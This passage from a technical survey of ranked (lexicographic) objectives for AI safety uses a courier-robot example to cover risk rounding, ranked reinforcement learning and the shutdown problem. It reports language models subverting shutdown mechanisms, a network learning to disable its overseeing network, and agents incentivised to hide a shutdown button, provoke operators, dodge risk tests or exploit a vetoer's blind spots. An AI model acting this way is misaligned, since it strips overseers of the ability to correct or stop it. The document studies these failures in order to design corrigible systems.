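Suppose the courier rounds the chance of harm to the nearest 0.01 and its value tier includes a penalty of 1,000,000 for the harm. Route B's 0.001 chance of harm rounds to zero, so the robot prefers it to route A once R exceeds 1,010, as it did with the finite penalty alone. A 0.006 chance of harm rounds to 0.01, so the robot never prefers a route with that risk to route A, whatever the reward. The robot therefore applies a finite penalty to risks below 0.005 and a prohibition to risks above that. In a strict ranking, a fine for harm in the earnings tier gave no extra protection,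 but here it is the only protection against risks that round to zero.

Rounding expected violations, unlike ignoring small probabilities, still takes unlikely catastrophes into account. A one in a million chance of killing one person gives 0.000001 expected deaths, which the courier would round to zero. The same chance of killing a billion people gives 1,000 expected deaths, which would still count. But a mugger can exploit this by raising the stakes. If he claims that an ordinary delivery will kill 10²⁰ people, even a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ gives 100,000 expected deaths, and the courier will not deliver the parcel unless staying at the depot looks just as dangerous.

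The method also allows risks to add up. If each trip has a 0.004 chance of harm, the risk of each trip rounds to zero, but a hundred trips have 0.4 expected harms. Barrington suggests in a footnote that the agent could round more finely after it has taken some risk, but he gives no formula, and strict versions would soon prevent the robot from making trips. For example, if the largest permitted risk started at 0.0025 and halved with every trip, the total would stay below 0.005, but by the twentieth trip the robot could accept a risk of only about 5 in a billion.

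Unlike ordinary lexicographic utilities, this theory gives up independence as well as continuity. Barrington shows this with a case in which Ronnie aims a 100-chamber revolver, with one chamber loaded, at Amber. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. If the loaded chamber is the one that will fire, pulling the trigger kills Amber, and not pulling it lets many other people die. If it is any other chamber, pulling the trigger only frightens her. Suppose a 0.01 chance of killing rounds to zero. Then Ronnie should pull the trigger if enough lives are at stake. But if he knew that the loaded chamber would fire, his duty would forbid pulling the trigger, and if he knew that it would not, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. So he should pull the trigger while he is uncertain, even though he should not pull it whichever of the two he learned.

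Barrington replies that such choices are not irrational for an agent that judges acts by more than their outcomes. Yet Ronnie also has a reason not to check the revolver, because if he looks, he will not pull the trigger and will lose the 0.01 chance of saving many people. As a safety measure, the same rule could give an AI system a bad incentive, since the system could do better by its own standards if it avoided a test that might reveal a forbidden risk.

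Barrington suggests two ways to train such a system. The first is to base the reward on the risk the system took as well as on the outcome. If a painkiller has a 50% chance of killing a patient, the system is punished for prescribing it even when the patient recovers. The second uses two modules, a maximiser that proposes actions and a vetoer that blocks those that are too risky. Barrington notes that a similar arrangement has worked in limited settings. He expects the maximiser to stop valuing actions that the vetoer would block. But it could also learn to propose harmful actions whose risk the vetoer underestimates, because these earn a reward too. Barrington accepts that a system will look for loopholes in its duties, so the designers still have to specify the duties precisely and make sure the system learns them.

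## Ranked objectives in decisions over time

A working courier robot makes thousands of choices, and each one affects which choices come later, so its behaviour is harder to analyse than a single choice of route. Its designers have to decide how harms and earnings at different times combine, and they need an algorithm that finds a good plan without listing every possible future.

### States, actions and policies

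Reinforcement learning usually treats such problems as Markov decision processes, which have a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state and reward. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For the courier, a state might include its location, remaining parcels and battery level.

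A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The usual goal is to maximise the expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 at every step forever is worth 100.

The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking it now and following some policy afterwards. Q* is this value when the later choices are optimal. In a finite process with γ below 1, a policy is optimal from every starting state exactly when it always takes an action with the highest Q*. The agent can therefore plan by comparing one number per action, whereas with a ranked objective it would have to compare a list of numbers for each action.

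### How ranked utilities add up over time

Shakerinava and colleagues start from preferences over sequences of events and derive the rewards from them. Let e·τ be the history that begins with event e and continues with τ. By their memorylessness axiom, u(τ) and u(e·τ) rank the possible futures in the same way unless e makes the future irrelevant, so they are two utility functions for the same preferences. Two such functions can differ only by a lower-triangular transformation with a positive diagonal. This gives the recursion

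u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

where r(e) is a list of rewards and Γ(e) is the lower-triangular matrix. For an event that makes the future irrelevant, Γ(e) is zero. With two tiers, the recursion is

u₁(e·τ) = r₁(e) + Γ₁₁(e)·u₁(τ)
u₂(e·τ) = r₂(e) + Γ₂₁(e)·u₁(τ) + Γ₂₂(e)·u₂(τ).

The diagonal entries Γ₁₁ and Γ₂₂ work like discount factors, except that each tier has its own and both can vary from event to event. Γ₂₁ adds a multiple of the higher tier to the lower one. Earlier work on ranked rewards typically left this term out.

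A stronger axiom about delay makes Γ(e) a single discount factor γ for every tier and event. This is the most familiar form, but it also discounts the harm. If γ is 0.99, a harm 100 steps away counts 37% as much as one now, so the robot would prefer a 0.0027 chance of harm then to a 0.001 chance now.

### One infinitely bad outcome

Under the Safety First axiom, with its single infinitely bad outcome, Shakerinava and colleagues derive a different form with two tiers. A safe history has utility (0, v), where v is its ordinary utility, and a harmful one has utility (−1, 0). If an event e neither causes the harm nor ends the history, the recursion becomes

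u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))·r(e) + γ(e)·u₂(τ)).

The top tier, u₁(τ), is minus the probability of harm, so 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the history is safe. Today's earnings therefore count only if no harm follows.

The top tier has no discount because Γ₁₁ is 1, so a harm in ten years is as bad as a harm tomorrow. The courier's designers probably want this, but they may be less happy that a harm makes everything after it irrelevant. If the courier can still drive after injuring someone, these preferences give it no reason to avoid injuring someone else. A top tier that counts harms would give it a reason, but would also make two harms worse than one, and Safety First allows only one infinitely bad level.

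### Four steps on a dangerous street

Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the two tiers with a four-step planning problem. Leaving a green, red or blue state carries a 0.1 probability of the unsafe outcome, and grey states give rewards. From the green state, the optimal policy goes left because that is safer, even though it gives up a high reward on the right. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so the policy goes right for the larger reward.

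For the courier, the same pattern appears on a street with five stops in the order West, green, red, blue, East. The robot must leave a coloured stop at each step, but it can stay at either end. It earns 1 for each step that it spends at West and 10 for each step at East. With no discounting, the plans compare as follows:

| Start and direction | Risky departures | Steps at the end stop | Expected list |
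|---|---|---|---|
| Green, left | 1 | 3 at West | (−0.1, 2.7) |
| Green, right | 3 | 1 at East | (−0.271, 7.29) |
| Red, left | 2 | 2 at West | (−0.19, 1.62) |
| Red, right | 2 | 2 at East | (−0.19, 16.2) |

The recursion gives the second row by working backwards from East, where one step is worth (0, 10). Leaving blue leads to harm with probability 0.1 and to East otherwise, so its value is 0.1 × (−1, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 10) = (−0.1, 9). The same calculation gives (−0.19, 8.1) for leaving red, which comes before blue, and (−0.271, 7.29) for leaving green, which comes first.

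The robot with ranked objectives goes left from green, however large the reward at East. With a finite penalty for harm instead of a ranking, it would go left only if the penalty exceeded about 27, and a larger reward at East would raise that threshold. If the robot received a reward of 4 for safely leaving green, the plan to go left would have a value of (−0.1, 6.3), because it would receive the 4 in the 90% of cases without harm.

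### What optimal policies keep and lose

Dropping continuity changes surprisingly little here. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in a finite process with every diagonal entry of Γ below 1, a policy is optimal from every starting state exactly when it always takes actions whose list of Q*-values ranks highest. So there is always an optimal policy that needs no randomness, memory or knowledge of where the agent started.

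Their proof handles one tier at a time. The first step uses ordinary theory to find the best actions for the top tier in each state. Removing all other actions leaves a smaller process in which every policy is optimal for the top tier. The top tier's contribution to the second tier is then fixed, so the second tier is an ordinary problem with a single reward. The same step applies to it and to each tier below.

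The theorem does not cover the Safety First form, where Γ₁₁ is exactly 1. The conclusion still holds for avoiding harm if the earnings tier is discounted. Let h be the lowest attainable chance of harm from the robot's current state, with h = 1 once the harm has happened. If the robot always takes a safest action, the expected value of h stays the same from step to step, so the chance that the harm has happened never exceeds the initial value of h.

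When the top tier is a goal that the agent must reach, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose a robot's top tier is the probability that it eventually delivers a vaccine, and its lower tier gives a reward of 1 for every step it waits. Waiting one more step never reduces the chance of eventual delivery, so any plan to deliver can be improved by waiting one step longer, and the robot never delivers. Discounting the top tier would solve this problem, but when the top tier is about avoiding a harm, discounting would again make the agent prefer later accidents.

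#### Constrained decision processes

Engineers more often use constrained Markov decision processes, in which the agent maximises expected reward while keeping the expected value of some cost below a limit. Suppose the courier's limit on the probability of harm is 0.0005. Route A is harmless and earns 10, while route B has a 0.001 chance of harm and earns 1,000. Route B breaks the limit, but a robot that chooses between the routes by tossing a fair coin has a 0.0005 chance of harm, which the limit allows, and earns 505 on average. The coin toss is therefore better than either route, which violates the independence axiom. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the odd features of constrained processes to their violation of this axiom, which ranked utilities satisfy.

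The best action can also depend on where else the robot might have started. Suppose it starts half of its days at a second depot, where every route has a 0.001 chance of harm. Those days use up the whole average allowance of 0.0005, so the robot must now always take route A at the first depot, even though nothing there has changed. A ranked robot takes route A there with or without the second depot.

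A ranked objective gives the same result as a constraint that limits risk to the lowest attainable level. Shakerinava and colleagues show this with a robot whose shortest path to a target crosses an unsafe region. The robot goes around the region if it has a ranked objective or a risk limit of zero. With a finite penalty or a limit above zero, it may cut through a corner of the region. If every path crosses the region, however, no path satisfies a limit of zero, but the ranked objective still identifies a best path, so designers who don't know how much safety is attainable may prefer ranking.

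### Solving one tier at a time

The proof for ranked processes also suggests an algorithm that first computes the best attainable top-tier value in every state, usually by working backwards from the end. In each state, the algorithm keeps only the actions that achieve that value. It then optimises the second tier using only those actions, and repeats these steps for later tiers.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) applies this procedure to journeys where the top tier is the largest single cost and a lower tier can be the total cost. The largest cost doesn't satisfy memorylessness. Before the agent meets a cost of 5, a future with a largest cost of 3 is better than one with a largest cost of 4, but afterwards the two are equally good. The algorithm therefore adds the largest cost so far to the state, which lets the agent plan without any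 other record of its past.

The same algorithm keeps every action whose top-tier value is within a small amount ε of the best, a margin called the slack. Slack is close to essential for an agent that learns from experience.

### Why learning needs slack

Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári brought ranked objectives into reinforcement learning in 1998 with an algorithm that allowed no slack. In 2015, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib published a version of value iteration, a standard planning method, for ranked objectives. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, Wray and his coauthors proved that this version converges if each objective has some slack.

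Planning with known probabilities can find exact ties, but learned values almost never tie. Suppose two routes both have a true harm probability of 0.001, and after many simulated trips the robot's estimates are 0.00099871 and 0.00100214. Without slack, the robot takes the first route no matter how much more the second one earns. More data brings the estimates closer together but doesn't make them equal, so earnings never influence the choice. With a slack of 0.00001, the robot treats the routes as tied on harm and can choose between them by earnings.

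Gradually reducing the slack to zero may not work either, according to Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. If the slack shrinks faster than the errors in the estimates, the robot may keep treating two equally safe actions as different forever. They expect a very slow reduction to work in practice. They also suggest setting the slack as a proportion of the best value, or storing values at low precision so that rounding creates the ties.

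Slack can also cause losses in the top tier. If the slack is τ, the agent can lose up to τ at every step, so its discounted total loss can reach τ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.999, a slack of 0.00001 can therefore lead to a total loss of 0.01. Skalse and colleagues show that this can happen in a process with one state and two actions, where one action gives a reward of τ and the other gives none. An agent that always chooses the second action loses the full amount. Philosophers object to the same accumulation of small risks in probability thresholds.

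Measuring slack from the best available action avoids the cycle that arose from comparing routes in pairs, but it makes choices depend on which other actions are available. In the earlier example, routes G, H and J had harm probabilities of 3, 2 and 1 in a million and earnings of 30, 20 and 10. With a slack of 1.5 in a million, the robot keeps J and H and takes H, which earns more. If J closes, H becomes the safest route, G comes within the slack, and the robot switches to the riskier G, even though it wasn't going to use J.

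### Learning from trial and error

Skalse and colleagues developed two families of algorithms. The first keeps a separate table of estimated Q-values for each tier. In each state, the agent starts with all its actions, removes those whose first-tier estimate is more than τ below the best, then does the same with the second tier, and so on. It picks at random from what remains, and sometimes tries a completely random action to gain experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for every tier i towards

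reward in tier i + γᵢ × the best tier-i estimate in the next state,

where the best estimate covers only actions that survive the tests for the higher tiers. Setting τ to 0 gives the algorithm of Gábor and his co-authors.

For this family, Skalse and colleagues prove convergence to an optimal ranked policy under five conditions:

- The process has finitely many states and actions.
- All rewards are bounded.
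- Each tier has a discount factor below 1, or every policy eventually reaches a terminal state.
- The learning rates shrink at a suitable speed, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The slack τ is above 0 but below the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions in the same state and tier.

As printed, the last condition fails whenever two actions tie exactly, because the smallest difference is then 0. Yet lower tiers matter only when there are ties. The condition makes sense if it refers to the smallest non-zero difference, and the main step of the proof works under that reading. But designers usually can't know this difference in advance.

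For an arbitrary slack, Skalse and colleagues prove the weaker result that the losses in the first and second tiers are eventually at most τ/(1 − γ) each. They have no similar guarantee for the third tier or below, because the slack may admit actions that a true ranking would exclude, and those actions could have any value in the third tier.

The second family works directly on a policy with adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The agent improves the top objective K₁ fastest. More slowly, it improves K₂ while keeping K₁ no more than τ below the level k₁ that it has reached. To enforce this limit, it maximises

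K₂ + λ(K₁ − k₁ + τ)

and raises the multiplier λ whenever K₁ falls too low. At any moment, the agent is therefore following a weighted sum of its objectives, but the algorithm adjusts the weights during learning. This method needs slack for a further reason. In the earlier case of the courier's driving speed, no finite weight reproduced the ranking, so λ would have to grow without limit as τ shrank to zero.

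This second family has the same guarantees as the standard algorithm it builds on. With one common algorithm, the policy converges to a point that small changes can't improve much. With another, it approaches a true optimum, but only under strong assumptions about the networks.

#### Three simulated tests

Skalse and colleagues first tested how learning time grows with the number of tiers, using random processes with 256 or 512 states and four actions. The time grew less than proportionally. They then compared their algorithms with three methods for constrained problems, running each method ten times on each of three tasks.

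In CartSafe, a cart balances a pole and incurs a cost when it leaves a safe region. The algorithms with ranked objectives all learned fairly safe policies. The one based on Q-values earned the most reward among the safer methods, while the two policy-based ones reduced the cost further but earned less reward.

In GridNav, an agent crosses a grid with unsafe squares, and at each step it has a 10% chance of moving in a random direction. The Q-value algorithm was the safest but earned no reward. The policy-based algorithms were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned the most reward.

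In the third task, a car had to cross a busy junction. Every algorithm caused about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but the ranked ones still learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the agents improved on the second objective when the first was too hard. Designers of a real car would see it differently, because a ranked objective doesn't make an agent stop if it can't learn to be safe. An agent that finds all its options equally dangerous will choose by reward.

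### Removing conflicts between objectives

*LPPG-RL* (2025) criticizes the Q-value algorithms for filtering actions one by one, which requires a list of actions that a robot arm with continuously adjustable joints doesn't have. It also objects that the policy-based algorithms need thresholds that fit the scale of the rewards, which designers have to know beforehand or find by repeated tuning.

*LPPG-RL* instead projects gradients, as does the Lexicographic Projection Algorithm that Tercan and Prabhu published in 2024. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters improves an objective fastest. Suppose the gradient for safety, the top tier, is (1, 0) and the gradient for earnings, a lower tier, is (−3, 4). Following the earnings gradient would worsen safety because its first entry is negative. Removing the part that opposes the safety gradient leaves (0, 4),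 which still improves earnings and, for a small enough step, leaves safety almost unchanged. With several higher tiers, removing one conflict can create another, so *LPPG-RL* repeats the projections using an established method for satisfying many constraints at once.

In 2025, Xue and colleagues proved the first bounds on how much experience agents with ranked objectives need, in processes where values depend linearly on known features.

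Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, apply ranking and projection to language models. They train several specialist models, each for a different objective, such as correct answers or concise ones. A student model then solves mathematical problems, and the training procedure checks each solution against the objectives in order. A wrong answer goes to the correctness specialist even if it is also too long, while a correct, well-reasoned answer that is too long goes to the conciseness specialist. The procedure corrects the student using the chosen specialist's word-by-word preferences, after removing any part that opposes a higher-ranked specialist. If the solution passes every check, the student keeps its behaviour.

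Jang and colleagues tested this on models with about 30 billion parameters. With two specialists, the student kept all of the gains in accuracy and reasoning quality, and 46.9% of the gain in conciseness. With four, it kept about 90% of the gains in accuracy and in correct reasoning, compared with about 57% for the next best method. A strict ranking would not permit losing about 10% of the gain in the top objective. They describe their method as a local heuristic that doesn't guarantee an optimal ranked policy. A single pass through the higher-ranked specialists can also leave some conflicts unresolved.

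### Learning safety from recorded data

Skalse's convergence result requires the agent to try every action, including harmful ones, repeatedly in every state. The courier would have to do this in simulation. Offline reinforcement learning avoids the problem by learning only from recorded behaviour, and *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a ranking of objectives to it.

The method trains a single policy in phases. The first phase reduces the expected cost by imitating recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to lower costs than usual. The second phase increases the expected reward in the same way, but subtracts from it the cost multiplied by λ, which grows while the estimated cost is above a limit κ. In both phases the policy must stay close to the recorded behaviour, because the value estimates are unreliable for actions outside the data. If there are several costs,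 such as crashes and speeding, each has its own phase, in order of priority.

In LexiSafe, the ranking describes the order of training. The second phase allows the policy to raise its cost again as long as the cost stays within κ, so the final problem is a constrained one, not the strict ranking the name suggests.

Yang and colleagues compared the single-cost version with five other methods on five tasks from Safety Gymnasium and seven from Bullet Safety Gym, two collections of simulated robots. BC-Safe imitates only the safe recordings. COptiDICE corrects for differences between recorded and desired behaviour, and CPQ penalises actions outside the data. FISOR imposes hard constraints, while LSPC-O uses separate models for safety and performance. The table gives averages over the twelve tasks. Rewards are normalised, and the cost limit is 1.

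| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 12 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| LSPC-O | 12 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| FISOR | 12 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| BC-Safe | 9 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| CPQ | 7 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| COptiDICE | 4 | 0.52 | 2.45 |

LexiSafe has the highest average reward and keeps the cost of every task within the limit κ. LSPC-O and FISOR also stay within the limit on every task, with much lower costs. FISOR's cost is lower than LexiSafe's on all twelve tasks, and LSPC-O's is lower on eleven. If avoiding cost ranked above reward, FISOR would come first and LexiSafe third. Yang and colleagues count any cost below the limit as equally safe, which is reasonable if κ separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, but it puts most of the responsibility on whoever chooses κ.

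The multi-cost version was tested in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with crashes ranked above speeding and then with the order reversed. In both cases, the higher-ranked cost fell before the other, and reward rose last while both costs stayed within their limits. For comparison, an ordinary algorithm was trained on reward minus a weighted sum of the two costs. The weight for speeding was fixed at 1, and none of the weights tried for crashes, from 10 to 5,000, gave a satisfactory policy.

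This is consistent with the earlier result that a large enough weight reproduces a ranking when rewards and risks are suitably bounded. That result assumes exact maximisation, and a large weight can make learning from limited data harder. LexiSafe's last phase also uses weighted costs, so the comparison favours phased training with weights that adapt during training over fixed weights.

Yang and colleagues also bound how far the learned policy can exceed the cost limit. The bound shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes four times as many recordings. The data requirement also grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ). At their discount factor of γ = 0.995, that is 200⁴, or 1.6 billion. The bound assumes that the recordings adequately cover the situations the new policy will encounter, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge is hard to check in practice.

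### Which transformations enforce a priority

Penalties, multipliers and filters all change the values of an agent's actions before it picks the one with the highest value. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, preprint, November 2026) proves which changes of this kind reliably enforce a priority. It responds to Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should have something like maternal instincts, and studies a "child" network that learns from a "mother" network not to neglect people in a small simulated world.

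Suppose an agent has permitted and forbidden actions in some situation and assigns its own value to each. A transformation replaces each value with a new number, using a rule that can differ between actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest new number. The transformation is meant to ensure that this action is always permitted, whatever values the agent assigns. Balogh proves that this holds exactly when every number a forbidden action could receive is below every number the best permitted action could receive.

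Several familiar methods fail this test if the agent's own values have no upper limit:

| Transformation of forbidden actions | Transformation of permitted actions | Always enforces the priority? |
|---|---|---|
| x − c, for a fixed penalty c | x | only if every x lies between −M and M, and c exceeds 2M |
| g·x, for a fixed g above 0 | x | no |
| −∞ | x | yes |
| σ(x), which lies between 0 and 1 | 1 + σ(x), which lies between 1 and 2 | yes |

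The first row is another version of the weight gap, and at exactly 2M a forbidden action can tie with a permitted one. Multiplying by a small g makes a forbidden action less attractive without excluding it. In one of Balogh's examples, a single reward of about 36 is enough to overcome a multiplier of 0.5, and a reward of about 34 million is enough to overcome a multiplier of 0.000001.

The third row is a veto. Balogh proves that the veto is the only transformation that works if the permitted actions keep their own values and those values can be any real numbers. Here −∞ doesn't cause the problems it caused as a utility, because the agent never multiplies it by a probability or adds it to anything. At least one action is also always permitted, because the rule permits the least harmful actions when none is good enough.

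The last row shows that a priority doesn't need infinite numbers. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps all real numbers to values between 0 and 1 and keeps their order. Adding 1 to the values of permitted actions then puts them above all forbidden ones. The agent does any averaging when it calculates x, before applying σ, so σ can't distort its ranking of gambles the way the arctangent can.

The proof takes the permitted set as given, so any protection depends on how the agent determines that set. In Balogh's simulated world, someone asks for water, the water is poisoned and two steps remain before the deadline. Doing another task first causes no immediate harm, but it leaves only harmful options at the next step. A filter that checks only for immediate harm permits the other task, while one that also checks for later harm permits only replacing the water. With a look-ahead filter of this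 kind, the networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes of the preprint's main experiment.

Looking ahead in that world means considering the worst result each action might lead to, however unlikely. This suits a small world where safe actions exist. On real streets, all routes would tie, as under Gilboa's worst-case comparison, so the filter would permit them all and the courier would choose by earnings alone.

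The veto also covers only the harms that its designers defined. When Balogh gave the child network an action that disabled the mother network during training, the child learned to use it if the reward for helping people was less than about 82% of the reward for its own task.

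## Ranked objectives for shutdown and correction

Balogh's child network learned to disable its mother network, which held back its reward. An agent with almost any goal has a similar reason to stop its operators from switching it off, because it can usually achieve more of the goal while it is running. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when its operators press a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well.

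In 2025, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that they would be shut down partway through. As Benavoli and colleagues recount, several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to complete the tasks. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt normally takes precedence over a user's requests.

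### Penalties and rewards for shutting down

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. For an agent with a shutdown button, they list five requirements on the utility function:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
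- It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it maximises its normal utility function.

A designer could try to meet these requirements by subtracting a penalty from the agent's utility for each violation, such as deceiving the operators or blocking the button. Soares and colleagues object that an agent that gains by misleading its operators will then look for ways to mislead them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They think it is a mistake to build a machine that runs such a search, even if it is likely to fail, because it would harm people if it succeeded. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by giving it a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

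The objection doesn't depend on the size of the penalty, so moving the penalty to a higher tier would not answer it. The agent would still gain in a lower tier from any trick that the penalty doesn't cover.

Another approach is to reward shutting down. In a model that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent acts once, the operators press the button or not, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent receives its normal utility. If they do, it receives c for shutting down and less for anything else. Suppose the courier robot expects 100 from a normal day and can spend 5 to change the chance of a press:

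| First action | Chance of a press | Utility without a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | 0.4 | 100 | 60 + 0.4c |
| Hide the button | 0.1 | 95 | 85.5 + 0.1c |
| Provoke the operators | 0.8 | 95 | 19 + 0.8c |

The robot hides the button if c is below 85 and provokes the operators if c is above 102.5. Soares and colleagues prove both effects for any action that carries a utility penalty and changes the chance of a press. Provoking the operators may be more dangerous, since an agent could deliberately cause harm to make them press the button.

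If the robot loses almost no utility through manipulation, both temptations disappear only when c is 100, the value of carrying on. But that value changes, and if a normal day becomes worth 300 while c stays at 100, the robot hides the button again. Stuart Armstrong's method of utility indifference is designed to keep the two values equal.

### Agents that care about the button

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three more general theorems about this difficulty. The first covers cases where an agent can influence only the chance that the button is pressed. The agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers that the button be pressed.

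According to the second theorem, an agent that makes enough distinctions to be useful will often have such a preference. Suppose the courier is indifferent between shutting down and continuing to run and earning 10. Then no other level of earnings can be exactly as good as shutdown. The courier prefers earning 20 to earning 10, so it also prefers earning 20 to shutting down, and by the same reasoning it prefers shutting down to earning 5.

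The third theorem shows that a patient agent will accept a loss now to influence whether someone presses the button later, and the more patient it is, the larger the loss it will accept. If hiding the button today raises the courier's chance of earning 100 in ten steps' time by 0.3, hiding it is worth 30γ¹⁰, where γ is the discount factor. That is about 10 if γ is 0.9 and about 27 if γ is 0.99.

The second theorem assumes that an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and ranked utilities satisfy both. Ranking outcomes in tiers is therefore not enough to make an agent indifferent to its shutdown button. Thornley has instead looked for a solution that uses incomplete preferences.

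### A value that depends on the instruction

Benavoli and colleagues keep completeness here but make the value of shutting down depend on what the human has asked for. In their model, each of the robot's options is a pair [a, x]. The first entry, a, is 1 if the robot shuts down and 0 if it keeps running, and x is what it does about its task. The human's instruction a* is 1 for "shut down" and 0 for "keep running". They set three requirements:

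- D1: when a* is 1, the robot never prefers to block the shutdown.
- D2: when a* is 0, the robot never prefers to cause a shutdown.
- D3: its preferences about the task don't depend on whether it shuts down, and its preference about shutting down doesn't depend on the task.

D3 reflects the idea that the button is an emergency stop, whose value should be the same whatever the robot is working on. With finitely many ways to do the task and a complete, transitive ranking, D3 implies that the utility is a sum:

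ν([a, x]) = ν₁(a) + ν₂(x).

Suppose the courier's task values ν₂ range from 0 to 20, and let s be the extra value of shutting down, ν₁(1) − ν₁(0). D1 requires shutting down with a task value of 0 to beat running with a task value of 20, so s must be above 20. D2 requires running with 0 to beat shutting down with 20, so s must be below −20, and no fixed s can meet both conditions. Benavoli and colleagues' Proposition 6 states that, given D3, D1 and D2 can both hold for all task options if and only if ν₁ depends on the instruction a*.

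The designers can therefore add a bonus, here called b, whenever the robot does what the instruction says. Any b above 20 is large enough for the courier. With b at 25, its utilities are:

| Instruction | Keeps running and earns 20 | Shuts down and earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running (button unpressed) | 45 | 0 |
| Shut down (button pressed) | 20 | 25 |

The robot obeys in both cases. But if it has three parcels to deliver, each worth 20, then after a press running is worth 60 and shutting down is still worth 25, so the robot ignores the button. The bonus has to exceed the total value of all the tasks, and the designers may not know how many there will be. An infinite bonus would make the robot obey, but ∞ + 60 equals ∞ + 20, so a robot told to keep running would gain nothing by delivering three parcels instead of one. Benavoli and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why it is hard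 to design agents that are both useful and willing to shut down.

Their Proposition 7 replaces the sum with a two-tier list. The top tier is 1 if the robot follows the instruction and 0 otherwise, and the lower tier is the task value.

| Instruction | Runs and earns 60 | Runs and earns 20 | Shuts down and earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running (button unpressed) | (1, 60) | (1, 20) | (0, 0) |
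| Shut down (button pressed) | (0, 60) | (0, 20) | (1, 0) |

The robot keeps running and earns 60 unless the button is pressed, in which case it shuts down regardless of how many extra parcels are at stake.

In the model, obedience is all or nothing, so all obedient options tie exactly at 1 and the agent chooses among them by earnings. On a real machine, any shutdown procedure might fail. If the top tier instead recorded the probability of obeying, exact ties would again be rare and earnings would almost never affect the choice.

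### Influencing the instruction

Benavoli and colleagues take the instruction as given, so D1 and D2 apply only once the robot has received it. Suppose the courier robot uses the same lists the evening before to compare two possible mornings. It can reach (1, 60) if the operators tell it to keep running and (1, 0) if they tell it to shut down. The top tier is the same in both, so the robot compares earnings, and it would give up any amount less than 60 to stop the operators from pressing the button. Thornley's first theorem applies again, this time because of the lower tier.

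The designers could equalise the lower tier by crediting the robot with 60 when it shuts down on request, but they would then have to keep updating this figure, as with the reward c. Benavoli and colleagues say they have not addressed decisions over time. They acknowledge Thornley's point that an agent may accept a loss now to manipulate the button later.

### What preference data can teach

Developers often train AI systems on people's choices between pairs of options. Benavoli and colleagues explain why a utility learned from these choices may not depend on the instruction. If the data don't include the instruction that was in force, the robot learns a single value for shutting down, based on the majority of the examples. It will then try to cause shutdown if people mostly chose shutdown, and try to prevent it if they mostly chose to keep the robot running. If the data include the instruction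 but have too few examples, the robot may obey in some tasks and not in others.

More data wouldn't fully solve this, because any finite set of choices that fits a strict ranking also fits a large enough finite bonus for obedience. The robot can't tell from those choices whether the human would still want obedience if the task were a thousand times more valuable. Benavoli and colleagues recommend building the top tier into the robot and having it learn only the task values.

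They also consider a robot that can let the human make the final choice. They assume that people sometimes make mistakes about tasks but never about shutdown, which they think is simple enough for anyone to understand. Their earlier results about deferring to humans then apply to the lower tier. A robot that is certain what a fallible human wants will not defer on tasks, because it expects to choose better itself, while an uncertain robot may defer.

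### Five objectives and their weights

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes an agent that also values honesty and a working off switch. Nayebi notes that utility indifference removes some incentives around shutdown but does not ensure honesty or obedience in the agents that an agent creates.

The analysis uses a game between an assistant and a human, each of whom sees only part of the situation. The assistant has an action in mind and can send the human a message. It then acts at once, bypassing the off switch, or waits for the human's decision, or shuts itself down. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off. The assistant scores each outcome with five separate utility functions, which Nayebi calls heads:

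| Head | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or shutting itself down | 5,000 |
| 2. Switch access | minus the change in the expected chance that the switch works, from −1 to 0 | 3,000 |
| 3. Truthfulness | 1 if every sentence in its message is true, −1 otherwise | 2,000 |
| 4. Low impact | minus the average change in a set of side measures, from −1 to 0 | 1,000 |
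| 5. Task | usefulness of the result, from −B to B | 1 |

Head 4 adapts attainable utility preservation, which penalises actions that change the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. In a February 2026 revision of the paper, Nayebi measures the change against what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing at that step, so the assistant isn't penalised for changes with other causes.

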